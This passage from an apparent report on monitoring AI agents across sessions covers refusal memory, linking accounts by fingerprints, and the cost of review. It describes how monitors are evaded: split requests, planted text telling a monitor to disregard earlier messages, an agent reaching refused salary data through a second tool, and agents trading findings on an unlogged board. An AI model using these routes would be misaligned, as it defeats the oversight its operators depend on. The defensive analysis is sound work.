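Sun and colleagues also ran an automated attacker, which succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. Versions that adapted to the defence succeeded at most 18% of the time, and more attempts barely helped them, partly because failed attempts stay in the memory and make the next related request easier to recognise. This is the best evidence that remembering what a seeker has already tried can substantially improve a monitor.

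However, it depends on harmless users wanting different things from attackers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested monitors, including a version of TwinGate, on 91 tasks where both groups wanted the same things. No practical monitor that stayed within the limits on false alarms stopped more than a few attacks.

TwinGate's memory is also short. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor can hold six million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate Sun and colleagues used to test the database, that is 100 minutes of traffic. They extend this by merging similar entries, and found little loss when the memory could hold only a quarter of the requests in the test, even with the fragments of each attack spaced as far apart as possible. At that ratio, the same processor would cover nearly seven hours. A refusal might still be in memory a few hours later, but without more hardware it would probably be gone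 the next day.

If the second payroll instance repeated the database query at 10:40, TwinGate would refuse it because of the first refusal, but the database already refuses that query. TwinGate would probably let the query to the reporting tool through, because it uses different words for an ordinary purpose. TwinGate was trained to recognize purpose from harmful goals in public safety benchmarks, not from the company's rules about who may see salaries.

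### Refusals inherited by the wrong person

Suppose a payroll officer with permission to read the salary table sends the database the same query at 10:15. A monitor that works like TwinGate would find the refusal from ten o'clock and repeat it. TwinGate uses no information about who is asking, because Sun and colleagues assume that attackers can fake it, so the monitor couldn't distinguish the officer from the employee. It would also refuse the employee again after the director's emailed approval at 10:20, because the query's wording would be unchanged and the monitor would have no information about the email.

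A longer memory also makes wrong refusals harder to escape. Suppose a service wrongly refuses a harmless request 5% of the time. If it judges each attempt afresh and the judgements are independent, someone who asks twice is refused both times in one case in 400. If the second attempt inherits the first decision, that rises to one in 20, and further attempts won't help. Inheriting refusals blocks retries by innocent users as well as attackers, and nothing in the request itself distinguishes the two.

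TwinGate's way of limiting memory use could make such a mistake last. It discards the entries that have gone longest without a match, and each new match renews a merged entry. A wrongly refused question would therefore stay in memory if many people kept asking it.

Security engineers have a related problem with tools that scan source code for flaws and raise many false alarms. *Memoir* (2026) describes a system that stores the reasons why past alarms were false and applies them to new ones. Each stored reason comes with rules for checking that it fits the new case. When the researchers removed this check, the system was more likely to dismiss real flaws because of unrelated memories. A monitor that remembers refusals needs a similar check to prevent the opposite error, which is blocking a request merely because it resembles one that somebody refused.

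### What a refusal record should hold

A stored refusal is of little use to a monitor without instructions for using it. Xu gave six models a conversation in which an assistant stated a piece of personal data, along with the correct value for that user, and asked them to detect whether the assistant had disclosed someone else's data. They averaged 68%, where guessing would give 50%, and one scored 49% despite having the correct value. When Xu added an explicit rule for comparing the two values, all six scored 100%. The models are old (the strongest in the wider study include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) and current ones may need less prompting, but a written rule is easy to add.

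The record should also be kept outside the agent. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) found across 4,416 trials that agents gradually stop following prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following instructions to do something. An agent's own recollection of a refusal is such a prohibition. Giving agents more memory may not fix this. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents that could retrieve past interactions committed more safety violations than an agent without memory when both processed the same ordinary emails.

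The following design is a synthesis of these findings and is untested. The middle column shows the entry for the payroll refusal.

| Field | Payroll entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Information withheld | Individual monthly salaries | Recognising the same information when it comes from another tool |
| Source and reason of the refusal | Payroll database; the role may not see individual salaries | Telling a deliberate decision from a fault |
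| Requester and task | The employee's account, the first agent instance, the budget | Finding later requests for the same purpose |
| Related answers already given | None | Noticing when a new answer would complete a set |
| What would lift the refusal | Approval by the finance director, or a change of role | Knowing what to look up before blocking anyone |
| Expiry | Completion of the budget, or a change to the rule | Preventing old refusals from accumulating |

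The first field should describe the information without containing it. Otherwise anyone who can read the refusal records can read the salaries. Even a description may reveal something sensitive, such as the existence of a list of planned redundancies, so the records need their own access rules.

How long a monitor keeps a record of a refusal should depend on the reason for it. If the refusal was caused by maintenance, the record should expire when the maintenance ends. If it was based on a person's role, the record should last until the role or the rule changes, although the monitor shouldn't need to keep it that long if it can look up the person's current permissions in the database. If a safety model classified a request as too dangerous to answer, the service should check the request again after updating the model, because the result may change. Once the task is finished, there is much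 less reason to keep a record of what an employee asked for. TwinGate, by contrast, drops entries when its memory fills up, whether or not the refusal still applies.

The comparison rule could consist of two questions. Would the answer give this task the information described in the record? If so, has someone with authority allowed it since? At 10:40 the monitor finds that the reporting tool is about to return one salary per employee for the same budget, so the answer to the first question is yes. It then looks for an approval. If the director gave one at 10:20 that covers the budget and not just the first instance, the query goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor holds the answer and asks the director. If the director approves at 11:00, the monitor would release the answer, but the log should still show that the request came before the approval.

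With this approach, the monitor checks again after a refusal but leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. It lets the payroll officer through at 10:15 because the database confirms the officer's permission. Someone must therefore keep permissions and approvals where the monitor can find them. This is far easier for an operator to do for its own agents than for a public service to do for strangers.

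The difficult part is deciding what counts as the same information. Xu measured the trade-off between missed leaks and false alarms by letting monitors compare two runs of the same request. A monitor that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. One that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless responses. Likewise, a refusal record that covers "individual salaries" will miss the two team totals, and one that covers "anything about staff costs" will repeatedly interrupt routine finance work. The field for related answers is meant to fall between the two. Once the employee has the March total, the monitor can check whether the April total would reveal one person's pay. But the record helps only with calculations that somebody foresaw.

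### Stored text that misleads the monitor

The red-teamers in Brown and colleagues' study tried to mislead the monitor with planted text, and CSTM-Bench includes similar attacks. In some, messages that look harmless in their own sessions form instructions to the monitor when it reads them together. Others end with a message telling the monitor to disregard what came before. If the monitor withdraws its alarm because of such a message, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed, since the monitor can't know whether the message is true. Azarafrooz doesn't report separately how often these messages succeed.

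Azarafrooz argues that the buffer reader avoids the first hazard because it never receives the messages joined together in full. This is only partly reassuring, because the filter keeps whatever is unusual for the agent's role. A message addressed to the monitor is very unusual, so it may be among the first things the buffer reader receives.

TwinGate is less exposed, because no language model reads its memory. An attacker could still try to fill the memory with entries that make TwinGate refuse harmless users. Sun and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew exactly what those users were about to ask, and the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. The thresholds are strict enough that a tampered request no longer matches the clean one.

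Stored text can also mislead by accident. If the first payroll agent's notes read "salary data unavailable", a later monitor might conclude that the database was down and that trying another tool was sensible. The reason in a refusal record should therefore come from the system that refused, and an approval should come from wherever the company keeps them. The monitor can use a line in the 10:40 session saying that the director agreed to decide where to look, but it shouldn't count the line as permission. It should treat all such text as evidence of what someone wrote, and keep it separate from its own instructions.

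### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive test would use real traffic in which the refusals are already known. An operator could take several months of its own agents' logs and list every case in which a person or system withheld information. For each case, the information's owners would establish whether the information later reached the same task and whether anyone had authorised that. Monitors would have to judge the same logs without seeing these findings.

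The test should compare monitors that read one session, the full log, a filtered selection of the log, or the current session plus any matching refusal record. The last should run with and without the ability to look up permissions, because the difference would show how many authorised people an inherited refusal blocks. Each version should use the same models, from at least three developers, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate. Otherwise, a monitor that misses cases because its threshold is too high could be mistaken for one that lacks the necessary history. Repeating the test with a day, a week and a month of history would show whether performance falls as the log grows.

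Testing whether a monitor with a longer memory notices more would require more cases than CSTM-Bench has. On the reworded set, the full-log reader caught 50% of campaigns and the buffer reader caught 73%. If those are their true rates, a test with separate cases for each monitor would need about 70 campaigns per monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a gap of ten points, it would need nearly 400 per monitor. Giving every monitor the same cases would reduce these numbers, but few organisations are likely to have enough confirmed campaigns, so several operators would probably have to pool theirs.

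## Can separate requests be traced to one seeker?

A monitor can apply an earlier refusal to a later request only if something connects the two. In the payroll case, both sessions ran under one employee's account, so the account name was enough. If the employee had asked a colleague to start the second session, the monitor would have needed another *linkage key*, a recorded feature shared by two sessions that makes it more likely they have the same seeker.

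The more candidate accounts there are, the stronger a key must be to link two of them. Suppose a service has a million accounts and one seeker holds ten of them. If we start from one of the ten and pick another account at random, the odds that it belongs to the same seeker are about 1 to 111,000. For a match on some feature to make it as likely as not that the two accounts share a seeker, such matches must be about 111,000 times as common between one seeker's accounts as between strangers' accounts. If the monitor first narrows the search to 1,000 accounts that asked about the same subject that week, and all ten are among them, a factor of 110 is enough.

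| Key | What it can link | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Repeated requests under one login | A second account, or a colleague's | People who share a login or a relay |
| Organisation or payment details | Accounts with one employer or one card | Separate cards, stolen credentials | Colleagues on unrelated work |
| Network and timing | Accounts that use the same addresses or act in step | Seekers who change networks or wait | People in the same office or on the same private network service |
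| Writing style and tool use | Sessions by one person or one script | Seekers who change their habits | People with similar habits, or agents built on the same model |
| Similar content | Rewordings of one request | Parts of a split request that don't resemble each other | Everyone interested in the subject |
| The protected item | Any route to the same information | Parts that nobody has recognised as leading to it | Everyone who wants the item |

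### Linking accounts that copy a model

The largest published cases of linkage concern *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but some companies covertly distill a competitor's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

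Anthropic linked accounts by combining network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made them harder to recognise as one operation, but their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

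In a later, larger case, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. One pool of almost 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, so neither could reliably link the accounts. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, because banning them one at a time leaves the rest of the network running.

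Even a correctly identified network may serve several seekers. Some of the accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot also saved at least some of the answers, so both it and its customers received them. If a monitor is meant to prevent copying of Claude, the seeker is Moonshot, but if it is meant to restrict access to dangerous information, the seeker may be a single customer whom Anthropic can't identify. It would be wrong to apply that customer's refusals to everyone else on the network.

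The size of these campaigns also made them unusually easy to notice. At the peak of the Alibaba case, the average account sent roughly 850 requests a day. Anthropic describes a prompt that looks harmless alone but is recognisable when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The split attacks that Sun and colleagues tested needed only a handful of requests each, far too few to form such a pattern. Success against distillation is therefore weak evidence that a service could link the requests in a small search for refused information.

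A developer may also see only part of a campaign. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, reports that the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI found that the companies spread their activity over several model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers for this reason. The agencies advise developers to look for anomalies in prompts, accounts, networks and usage, which cover most of the keys in the table.

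Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. For a campaign as large as Alibaba's, that would still leave between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges in three months. The reduction also doesn't measure how well requests can be linked to one seeker, because some of Anthropic's defences work without knowing who is asking. One such defence is to give users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the original.

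### The espionage case of November 2025

Investigators can also link accounts after detecting an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's account of the attack on thirty targets that Brown and colleagues cite as an example of pooled evidence. Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, whose sustained activity led to detection in mid-September 2025. Investigators then spent ten days establishing the full extent of the operation and banned accounts as they identified them.

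Anthropic therefore seems to have linked evidence across sessions mostly after it first detected the activity. That helped it find the rest of the operation, but a handful of intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic has since said it is prototyping earlier detection and developing new techniques for investigating distributed operations.

Starting from a known case is much easier than searching for unknown ones. With a million accounts, comparing every account with one suspect takes about a million comparisons, while comparing every account with every other takes about 500 billion, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. A refusal can also serve as a starting point, since it gives a monitor one request and one requester to compare with later traffic.

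### Linking sessions by tool use and style

If accounts and networks don't help, the way a session unfolds might. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this for attacks by one outsider on several of a company's agents. The agents share no memory, but all their traffic passes through one proxy, a gateway that records prompts, tool calls and times. Their method, A2FV, gives each session three fingerprints:

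- The structural fingerprint counts short sequences of tool calls, including whether each call succeeded and which tool the agent tried after a failure.
- The temporal fingerprint covers the number of calls, the gaps between them, the session's length and the sizes of the data returned.
- The stylistic fingerprint counts short strings of characters in the prompt, which reflect habits of punctuation and phrasing.

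Each fingerprint is a list of numbers. For two sessions $s$ and $s'$, A2FV measures how closely each pair of lists points in the same direction (the cosine similarity $k$) and adds up the results with fixed weights:

$$K(s,s')=0.6\,k_{\text{structure}}+0\,k_{\text{timing}}+0.4\,k_{\text{style}}$$

Park and colleagues chose the weights using labelled sessions and gave none to timing within a session. Coordinated timing between accounts, one of Anthropic's signals, is a different feature that A2FV doesn't measure.

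The synthetic benchmark has 2,000 sessions. About 70% are harmless, 15% are isolated attacks and 15% belong to campaigns of around a dozen sessions each. A2FV achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.82, meaning that a random pair of sessions from the same campaign scored higher than a random pair from different campaigns 82% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Structure alone reached 0.78, style 0.71 and timing 0.56.

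Existing per-session detectors, which were not designed to link sessions, scored between 0.51 and 0.52 on this task. Park and colleagues adapted them by treating two sessions as related if their suspicion scores were close. Unrelated sessions can easily have similar scores, so the result shows that suspicion scores are a poor way to link sessions, but it doesn't measure how well the detectors find attacks.

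The language models used as judges did no better, scoring 0.50 to 0.51, but they read the 2,000 sessions in 40 batches of 50 and could link only sessions in the same batch. If the batches were random, only about 2.5% of true pairs would fall in the same batch, and even a perfect judge would score about 0.51. These scores therefore don't show that language models are bad at linking sessions they can read together.

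A2FV's own result depends partly on style. In another test, each simulated attacker wrote in two styles and shared each style with other attackers. Park and colleagues compared pairs from the same attacker in different styles with pairs from different attackers in the same style. A2FV's AUC fell to 0.60. Structure alone scored 0.69, while style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it mostly linked different attackers who shared a style. Relying on style is a particular concern for agents, since thousands of unrelated users may run copies of one model that write in much the same way.

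### Why 0.82 is too weak to act on

The AUC of 0.82 comes from comparisons between campaign sessions only. In practice, a monitor also has to distinguish campaigns from ordinary work, and almost all pairs of sessions are unrelated. The 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, of which 1,728, or about one in 1,157, belong together.

Suppose A2FV did equally well on all of them, and the scores of related and unrelated pairs followed bell curves of equal width. With a threshold that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, it would find about 15% of the related ones. It would then make about 260 correct links and 20,000 false ones, so about one link in 78 would be correct. The actual ranking was somewhat better at the top, where 2 of the 20 highest-scoring pairs and 5 of the top 100 were correct, but that is still far too unreliable for blocking anyone.

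A link at the 1% threshold is 15 times as common among related pairs as among unrelated ones. Even in the search narrowed to 1,000 accounts, that ratio would have to be 110 to give even odds that two accounts share a seeker. A ratio of 15 would give only a 12% chance.

The score can still help investigators decide where to look, since 5 correct pairs in 100 is more than 50 times what random selection would find. Park and colleagues recommend using it that way after another monitor has filtered the traffic, with an analyst making the decision.

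### Keying on the protected item

A monitor can avoid most of these problems by tracking the information instead of the person. In the payroll case, it would check every answer that contains individual salaries, whoever asked. It would catch the 10:40 query even if a colleague had sent it from another account, and it wouldn't need payment details or fingerprints.

But the monitor would also stop the payroll officer and everyone else who has a reason to see salaries. If 40 people legitimately look at them in a day and one seeker gets around a refusal, only one of the 41 flags concerns the seeker. Inside a company, the monitor can clear the other 40 by looking up their permissions. A public service usually has no such list, so it must either refuse all 41 or answer all 41. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the defender with an answer key and one shared record faced the same choice. It stopped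 every attack only by refusing more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests.

The item is also difficult to recognise when a seeker asks for it in parts. Sun and colleagues gave a language model small sets of requests and asked whether each set completed a harmful task. To catch every set that did, they had to accept false alarms on 48.3% of the others. The model was fairly small (35 billion parameters). A stronger one would probably do better, but it would still have to identify which parts matter before it could track them.

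Matching requests by the item sought therefore works best as a first step. It narrows a million accounts to the few that asked for something a service has refused, and a shared payment card or employer may then be enough to identify the seeker. For a dangerous item that almost nobody needs, a service could refuse everyone it can't verify, without trying to link their requests.

### Identities for an operator's own agents

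An operator can record many of the links that a public service has to infer. When its system starts an agent, the operator can give that instance its own identifier and credentials, and record who requested the task and which other instance, if any, launched it. Every tool can then report its refusals to a central log under those identifiers. In the payroll case, the log would show that the database refused the first instance at 10:00, that the second received the salaries at 10:40, and that both were working for the same employee on the same budget.

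The system has to assign the identifiers, because an agent that could choose its own task number might launch a copy under a new number and break the link between their requests. Each tool also has to pass on the identifier of the instance that made the request. Otherwise, when an agent queries a database through a reporting tool, the database's log will show only the tool as the source.

Agents working on different tasks may still serve the same seeker. If two tasks contribute to one report, the second agent may be able to add information that the first was refused. The operator can find such connections by recording which instances wrote and read each file. But if it counts every file, a staff handbook that all agents read will link every agent in the company. A useful rule would count only files that could have carried the withheld information from one instance to another.

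All this depends on the log covering the channels agents use. Suppose 1,000 agents work on 200 tasks, five to a task. After one agent is refused, the operator needs to watch the other four on its task. If all 1,000 can exchange findings through an unlogged channel, such as the message board OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, any of the other 999 might obtain the information and pass it on. The operator then has the same problem as the operator of a public service, and Sun and colleagues' impossibility result applies to whatever passes through that channel.

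Records can also be lost later. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out that existing methods for tracing a multi-agent system's output rely on full execution records, and fail when an auditor has the text but no logs or agent identifiers. If someone pastes the salary lines into an email, the recipient can't tell which instance obtained them. If the operator kept its logs, it could still search them for the figures.

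### The price of linkage

A service can link today's request with last week's only if it has kept some record of last week's. Anthropic concluded from several cases of risky biological research that safe access requires information about accounts and institutions, and retaining enough data to notice misuse. It also found that state-linked researchers had abused arrangements under which Anthropic keeps no customer data. But a promise not to retain data also protects ordinary customers, including hospitals and law firms whose prompts contain other people's confidential information.

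Park and colleagues suggest storing fingerprints instead of prompts, keeping them only as long as the monitor needs them for comparison, and deleting harmless ones first. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a fingerprint of someone's writing can identify them. A service that can link a suspect's accounts by style could use the same data to link an employee's work account with the one they use to ask about reporting their employer. Removing the prompts before computing the fingerprints avoids this but reduces performance. The AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.78 on the synthetic benchmark, but on sessions from two real agent frameworks it fell from 0.66 to 0.56 and from 0.70 to 0.58, close to guessing.

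Identity verification links accounts more directly, but it excludes some people. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. In one biology case, the user had a privacy-focused email address with an automatically generated username and connected through rented US servers. Journalists and dissidents have good reasons to take similar precautions, and some can't safely give a company their documents. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible alternative, which could let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. Somebody would still have to issue the credentials and decide who qualifies.

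Linking requests to the wrong person can harm people who did nothing wrong. One account that Anthropic investigated was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that grouped requests by account would have added the criminals' refused requests to the company's record, and might have kept restricting its staff after the company replaced the key.

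Small errors can also join large numbers of strangers if a monitor treats links as transitive, so that linking A to B and B to C puts all three in one group. Take 1,000 unrelated accounts and suppose the monitor wrongly links each pair with a probability of 0.2%, independently of the others. Each account then has two false links on average. By a standard result on random graphs, the share $S$ of accounts in the largest group satisfies

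$$S=1-e^{-2S}$$

which gives about 80%. The monitor would treat roughly 800 strangers as one seeker, although it judged 99.8% of pairs correctly. At an error rate of 0.05%, the groups would stay small. A monitor can reduce the problem by requiring a new account to match several members of a group, or by comparing accounts only with the one that was refused.

### Measuring how much linkage is enough

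The most useful evidence would show how many additional campaigns each key catches and how many unrelated people it wrongly links. Developers have lists of accounts from confirmed distillation campaigns, and could hide some of those accounts to test which keys recover them. But the lists contain only the accounts that investigators linked. If investigators found most of them through shared payment cards, cards will look like an excellent key even if investigators missed many accounts that used separate cards.

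Park and colleagues suggest better sources, including incident investigations that identify the attacker without relying on writing style, and controlled tests by people whose identities the researchers know. A service could give each tester several accounts, mix their sessions with live traffic and ask them to obtain harmless test information that it has refused to provide. Some testers should need thousands of answers and others only four, because a key that detects the first group may miss the second completely.

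To measure false links, the service would also need accounts it knows belong to unrelated people, including colleagues in one office and customers of one relay. If a key links none of 30,000 such people to a refused tester, the service can be about 95% confident that the true false-link rate is below one in 10,000. On a service with a million users, up to 100 people could still be wrongly linked to each refusal it investigates.

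The service could then add keys one at a time, starting with those that need the least personal data. If it can find nearly all the testers by matching on the account and the protected item, it has little reason to store writing fingerprints or demand passports. If it finds only half, whether more keys are worth adding depends on what information it is protecting. A company might accept missing half of the attempts to learn a colleague's salary, but not half of the attempts to learn how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

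An operator can run a simpler version of this test on its own agents. It could place a made-up figure in a restricted database, deny one instance access to it, and let a second instance on the same task get it through another tool. If the figure appears in the finished work and the log doesn't connect the two instances, the operator has found a channel that it needs to record or close.

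## What long-window review costs, in money and false alarms

A service that can link sessions still has to pay for reading them, and it has to deal with the harmless ones it flags. The expense and the number of false alarms can both grow much faster than traffic.

Monitoring already takes a lot of computing when it covers one session at a time. *The Agent Knew* reports that a reasoning model uses 4 to 8 times as much computing to check an agent's action as the agent uses for its own turn. For agents built on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, the check takes 41 to 64 times as much. One check took 33 seconds, longer than the agents' own turns. When 24 checks ran together, each used about 3.2 seconds of processor time, so a million checks would need nearly 900 processor-hours.

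### How reading and comparing grow

Suppose 1,000 sessions arrive one after another, each 3,000 tokens long. A monitor that reads every session once reads 3 million tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each arrival reads

$$3{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+1{,}000)=3{,}000\times\frac{1{,}000\times 1{,}001}{2}\approx 1.5\text{ billion}$$

Reading once grows in proportion to the number of sessions, while rereading grows with its square.

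| What the monitor reads | Tokens for 1,000 sessions | Tokens for 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Each session once | 3 million | 300 million |
| A selection of 50 sessions at each arrival | 146 million | 15 billion |
| The whole log after every hundredth session | 16.5 million | 150 billion |
| The whole log at each arrival | 1.5 billion | 15 trillion |

At a dollar per million tokens, reading 100,000 sessions once would cost $300, and rereading the whole log each time a new session arrives would cost $15 million. Rereading it only after every hundredth session would cut that to $150,000, but a campaign could then finish before the next review.

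*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that the gap is usually smaller in practice, partly because a monitor doesn't have to run after every message. But generating a monitor's output also costs money. Some of the benchmark's monitors average five scores for each decision, and letting a monitor reason before it answers makes its output 10 to 100 times longer.

Comparing pairs of sessions with a numerical test is much cheaper than having a language model read the sessions, but it creates many more chances for error. A set of 100,000 sessions contains about 5 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 5,000 false links.

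### Designs that avoid rereading

Brown and colleagues considered grouping all earlier sessions afresh for each new request. With $N_t$ earlier sessions, each represented by a list of $d$ numbers, the work grows as $dN_t^2$. Even finding the most similar earlier sessions takes $dN_t$ steps. They instead compare each request with the centres of $M_t$ clusters, at a cost of

$$T_t=O(1)+O(dM_t+M_t\log M_t)+q_tC_{cc}$$

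The first term is the cost of the ordinary per-session monitor, which doesn't depend on the amount of history. The second is the cost of comparing the request with every centre and sorting the results. $C_{cc}$ is the cost of having a language model read related sessions, and $q_t$ is 1 if the request needs that reading and 0 otherwise.

With a million earlier sessions, 10,000 clusters and lists of 1,000 numbers, comparing the request with every cluster takes about 10 million multiplications. Comparing it with every earlier session would take a billion, and grouping everything afresh would take on the order of $10^{15}$. Few requests need the language model, so about 99% have hardly any extra delay. OpenAI's layered review saves money in the same way.

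The saving depends on keeping the number of clusters small. If every hundredth session starts a new cluster, and clusters never merge or expire, the total work still grows with the square of the traffic, though it is a hundred times less.

A fixed-size buffer, such as the 50-message one Azarafrooz tested, limits reading more strictly. If each entry were a 3,000-token session, every check would read 150,000 tokens. Over 1,000 sessions, this would cost a tenth as much as rereading everything, and over 100,000 sessions, a thousandth as much.

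Caching can reduce the cost further. When two prompts begin with the same text, a language model can reuse the computation for that part and process only the text from the first difference onward. Azarafrooz therefore puts the fixed instructions first, then the buffer, and the new message last. If the buffer's first 40 entries haven't changed since the previous check, the model has to process only the other ten and the new message. If the entries are reordered, the model has to reprocess everything from the first change in order.

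In Azarafrooz's test, on average only 44% of the buffer stayed unchanged at the front from one check to the next, so the model would have to reprocess more than half of it. The buffer puts the most unusual messages first, so a very unusual new message goes near the front and moves everything after it. This makes the messages most worth noticing the most expensive to process. Azarafrooz estimates that a buffer with 95% stability would cost about a tenth as much to run as one with 50%. A designer could get closer to that by listing entries in order of arrival with each one's rank beside it, although removing an old entry would still invalidate the cache from that point on.

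A chronological log is better suited to caching because new sessions go at the end and leave the rest unchanged. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, rereading the log at each of 1,000 arrivals would cost as much as reading about 150 million uncached tokens, which is still 50 times the cost of reading every session once. Even with caching, the total cost grows with the square of the number of sessions.

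### Refusing or reviewing

False alarms can be a bigger problem than the computing bill. Brown and colleagues report two false-positive rates for heavy background traffic. At the lower rate, 1.47%, a service would wrongly refuse 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. At the higher rate, which comes from a more sensitive setting, it would wrongly refuse 43,000. If 100 campaigns ran alongside those million conversations, and the monitor did as well as in the simulation, the more sensitive setting would catch about 19 more campaigns. The service would wrongly refuse nearly 1,500 more harmless conversations for each extra campaign caught.

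Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that letting a campaign's request through does $10,000 of damage, wrongly refusing a harmless request does $100 of damage, and a review costs $5 and always reaches the right answer. If a request has a probability $p$ of belonging to a campaign, the expected costs are

$$\text{allow: }10{,}000\,p\qquad\text{refuse: }100\,(1-p)\qquad\text{review: }5$$

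A service that can't review anything should refuse a request when $p$ is above about 1%. If it can review, it should do so when $p$ is between 0.05% and 95%, and refuse without a review only above that. When one request in 10,000 belongs to a campaign, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 is enough to justify a review, but an immediate refusal requires a ratio of about 190,000. A service without the option of a review would refuse at about 100. The dollar amounts are invented, but the thresholds for review and refusal will be far apart whenever a review costs much less than a wrongful refusal. A service that uses one threshold for both will either refuse too many people or review too few cases.

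Reviewers' time is also limited. If each case takes ten minutes, 14,700 false alarms take 2,450 hours, more than a year's work for one person. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends choosing the threshold from the monitor's scores on harmless traffic, so that the number of flags matches what reviewers can handle. Since misuse is rare, nearly every flagged case will be harmless, so a team that can read 500 cases per million conversations needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, roughly a thirtieth of 1.47%.

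Some monitors can't reach a false-positive rate that low. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless sessions, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 1%. One experimental monitor in the benchmark gave its top score to about a quarter of harmless runs, so its developers couldn't reduce its false-positive rate even to 10%. A service should check for this before it plans its reviews, because the only way to handle too many alarms with the same top score is to hire more reviewers.

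A review also has to happen before the answer goes out if it is to stop a disclosure. In the payroll case, the reporting tool could hold the salary lines for an hour while the finance director looks at the request, and the delay would hardly affect the budget. Someone chatting with a public assistant won't wait an hour, so the service has to review the case after answering. It can still close an account or fix a tool at that point, but it can't take back the answer.

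Another option is to make false alarms less harmful. *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in restricted environments, describes a set-up in which Claude Opus 4.8 receives any request that the stronger Claude Fable 5 declines. The agent notices nothing unusual. A harmless user who triggers a false alarm gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so the service can set a lower threshold. But this protects only information that the weaker model can't supply. It wouldn't protect salaries, because any model can repeat figures from a table.

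### What one investigation cost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an estimated cost for reviewing many related sessions after the event. The investigators examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits to run models for the review. That is roughly $300 per transcript, not including the investigators' time.

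Much of the expense came from having GPT-5.6 Sol read the full set of transcripts twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, each pass would have covered 3.9 billion tokens, and all twelve about 47 billion. Reading once keeps the cost proportional to the number of sessions, but the reviewer has to know beforehand what to look for.

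The investigators were limited more by a lack of time to check results than by computing speed. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed them 400 million tokens a minute, enough to get through 3.9 billion in about ten minutes. But their AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators couldn't make much use of several sweeps. These included the sweeps on large joint projects and on how agents organised themselves into teams, both important topics for a study of coordination between sessions.

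The AI agents were also unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that people couldn't have read so much material in the time available. The $400,000 paid for a quick, useful investigation whose details the investigators could only partly verify.

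Choosing which transcripts to read mattered at least as much as the budget. The first set, about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of intrusion, contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. A later search for the address of the message board that the agents had used produced 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two sets covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Both searches cost little, but reading the first set more carefully could not have recovered what it left out. The investigators could run the better search only because they already knew about the board.

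### How long to remember

A window is the period over which a monitor compares sessions. If the window is one day, a seeker can avoid comparison by waiting a day between requests, so collecting four pieces of information takes three days. With a 30-day window, it takes 90 days. In general, someone who needs $k$ pieces can keep any two requests out of the same window of length $W$ by spreading them over about $(k-1)W$, so the window delays a patient seeker without stopping them.

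How much that delay helps depends on the information. If the payroll budget is due on Friday, a salary figure that arrives the following month is no use for it, so a one-week window would be enough. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are just as useful three months later.

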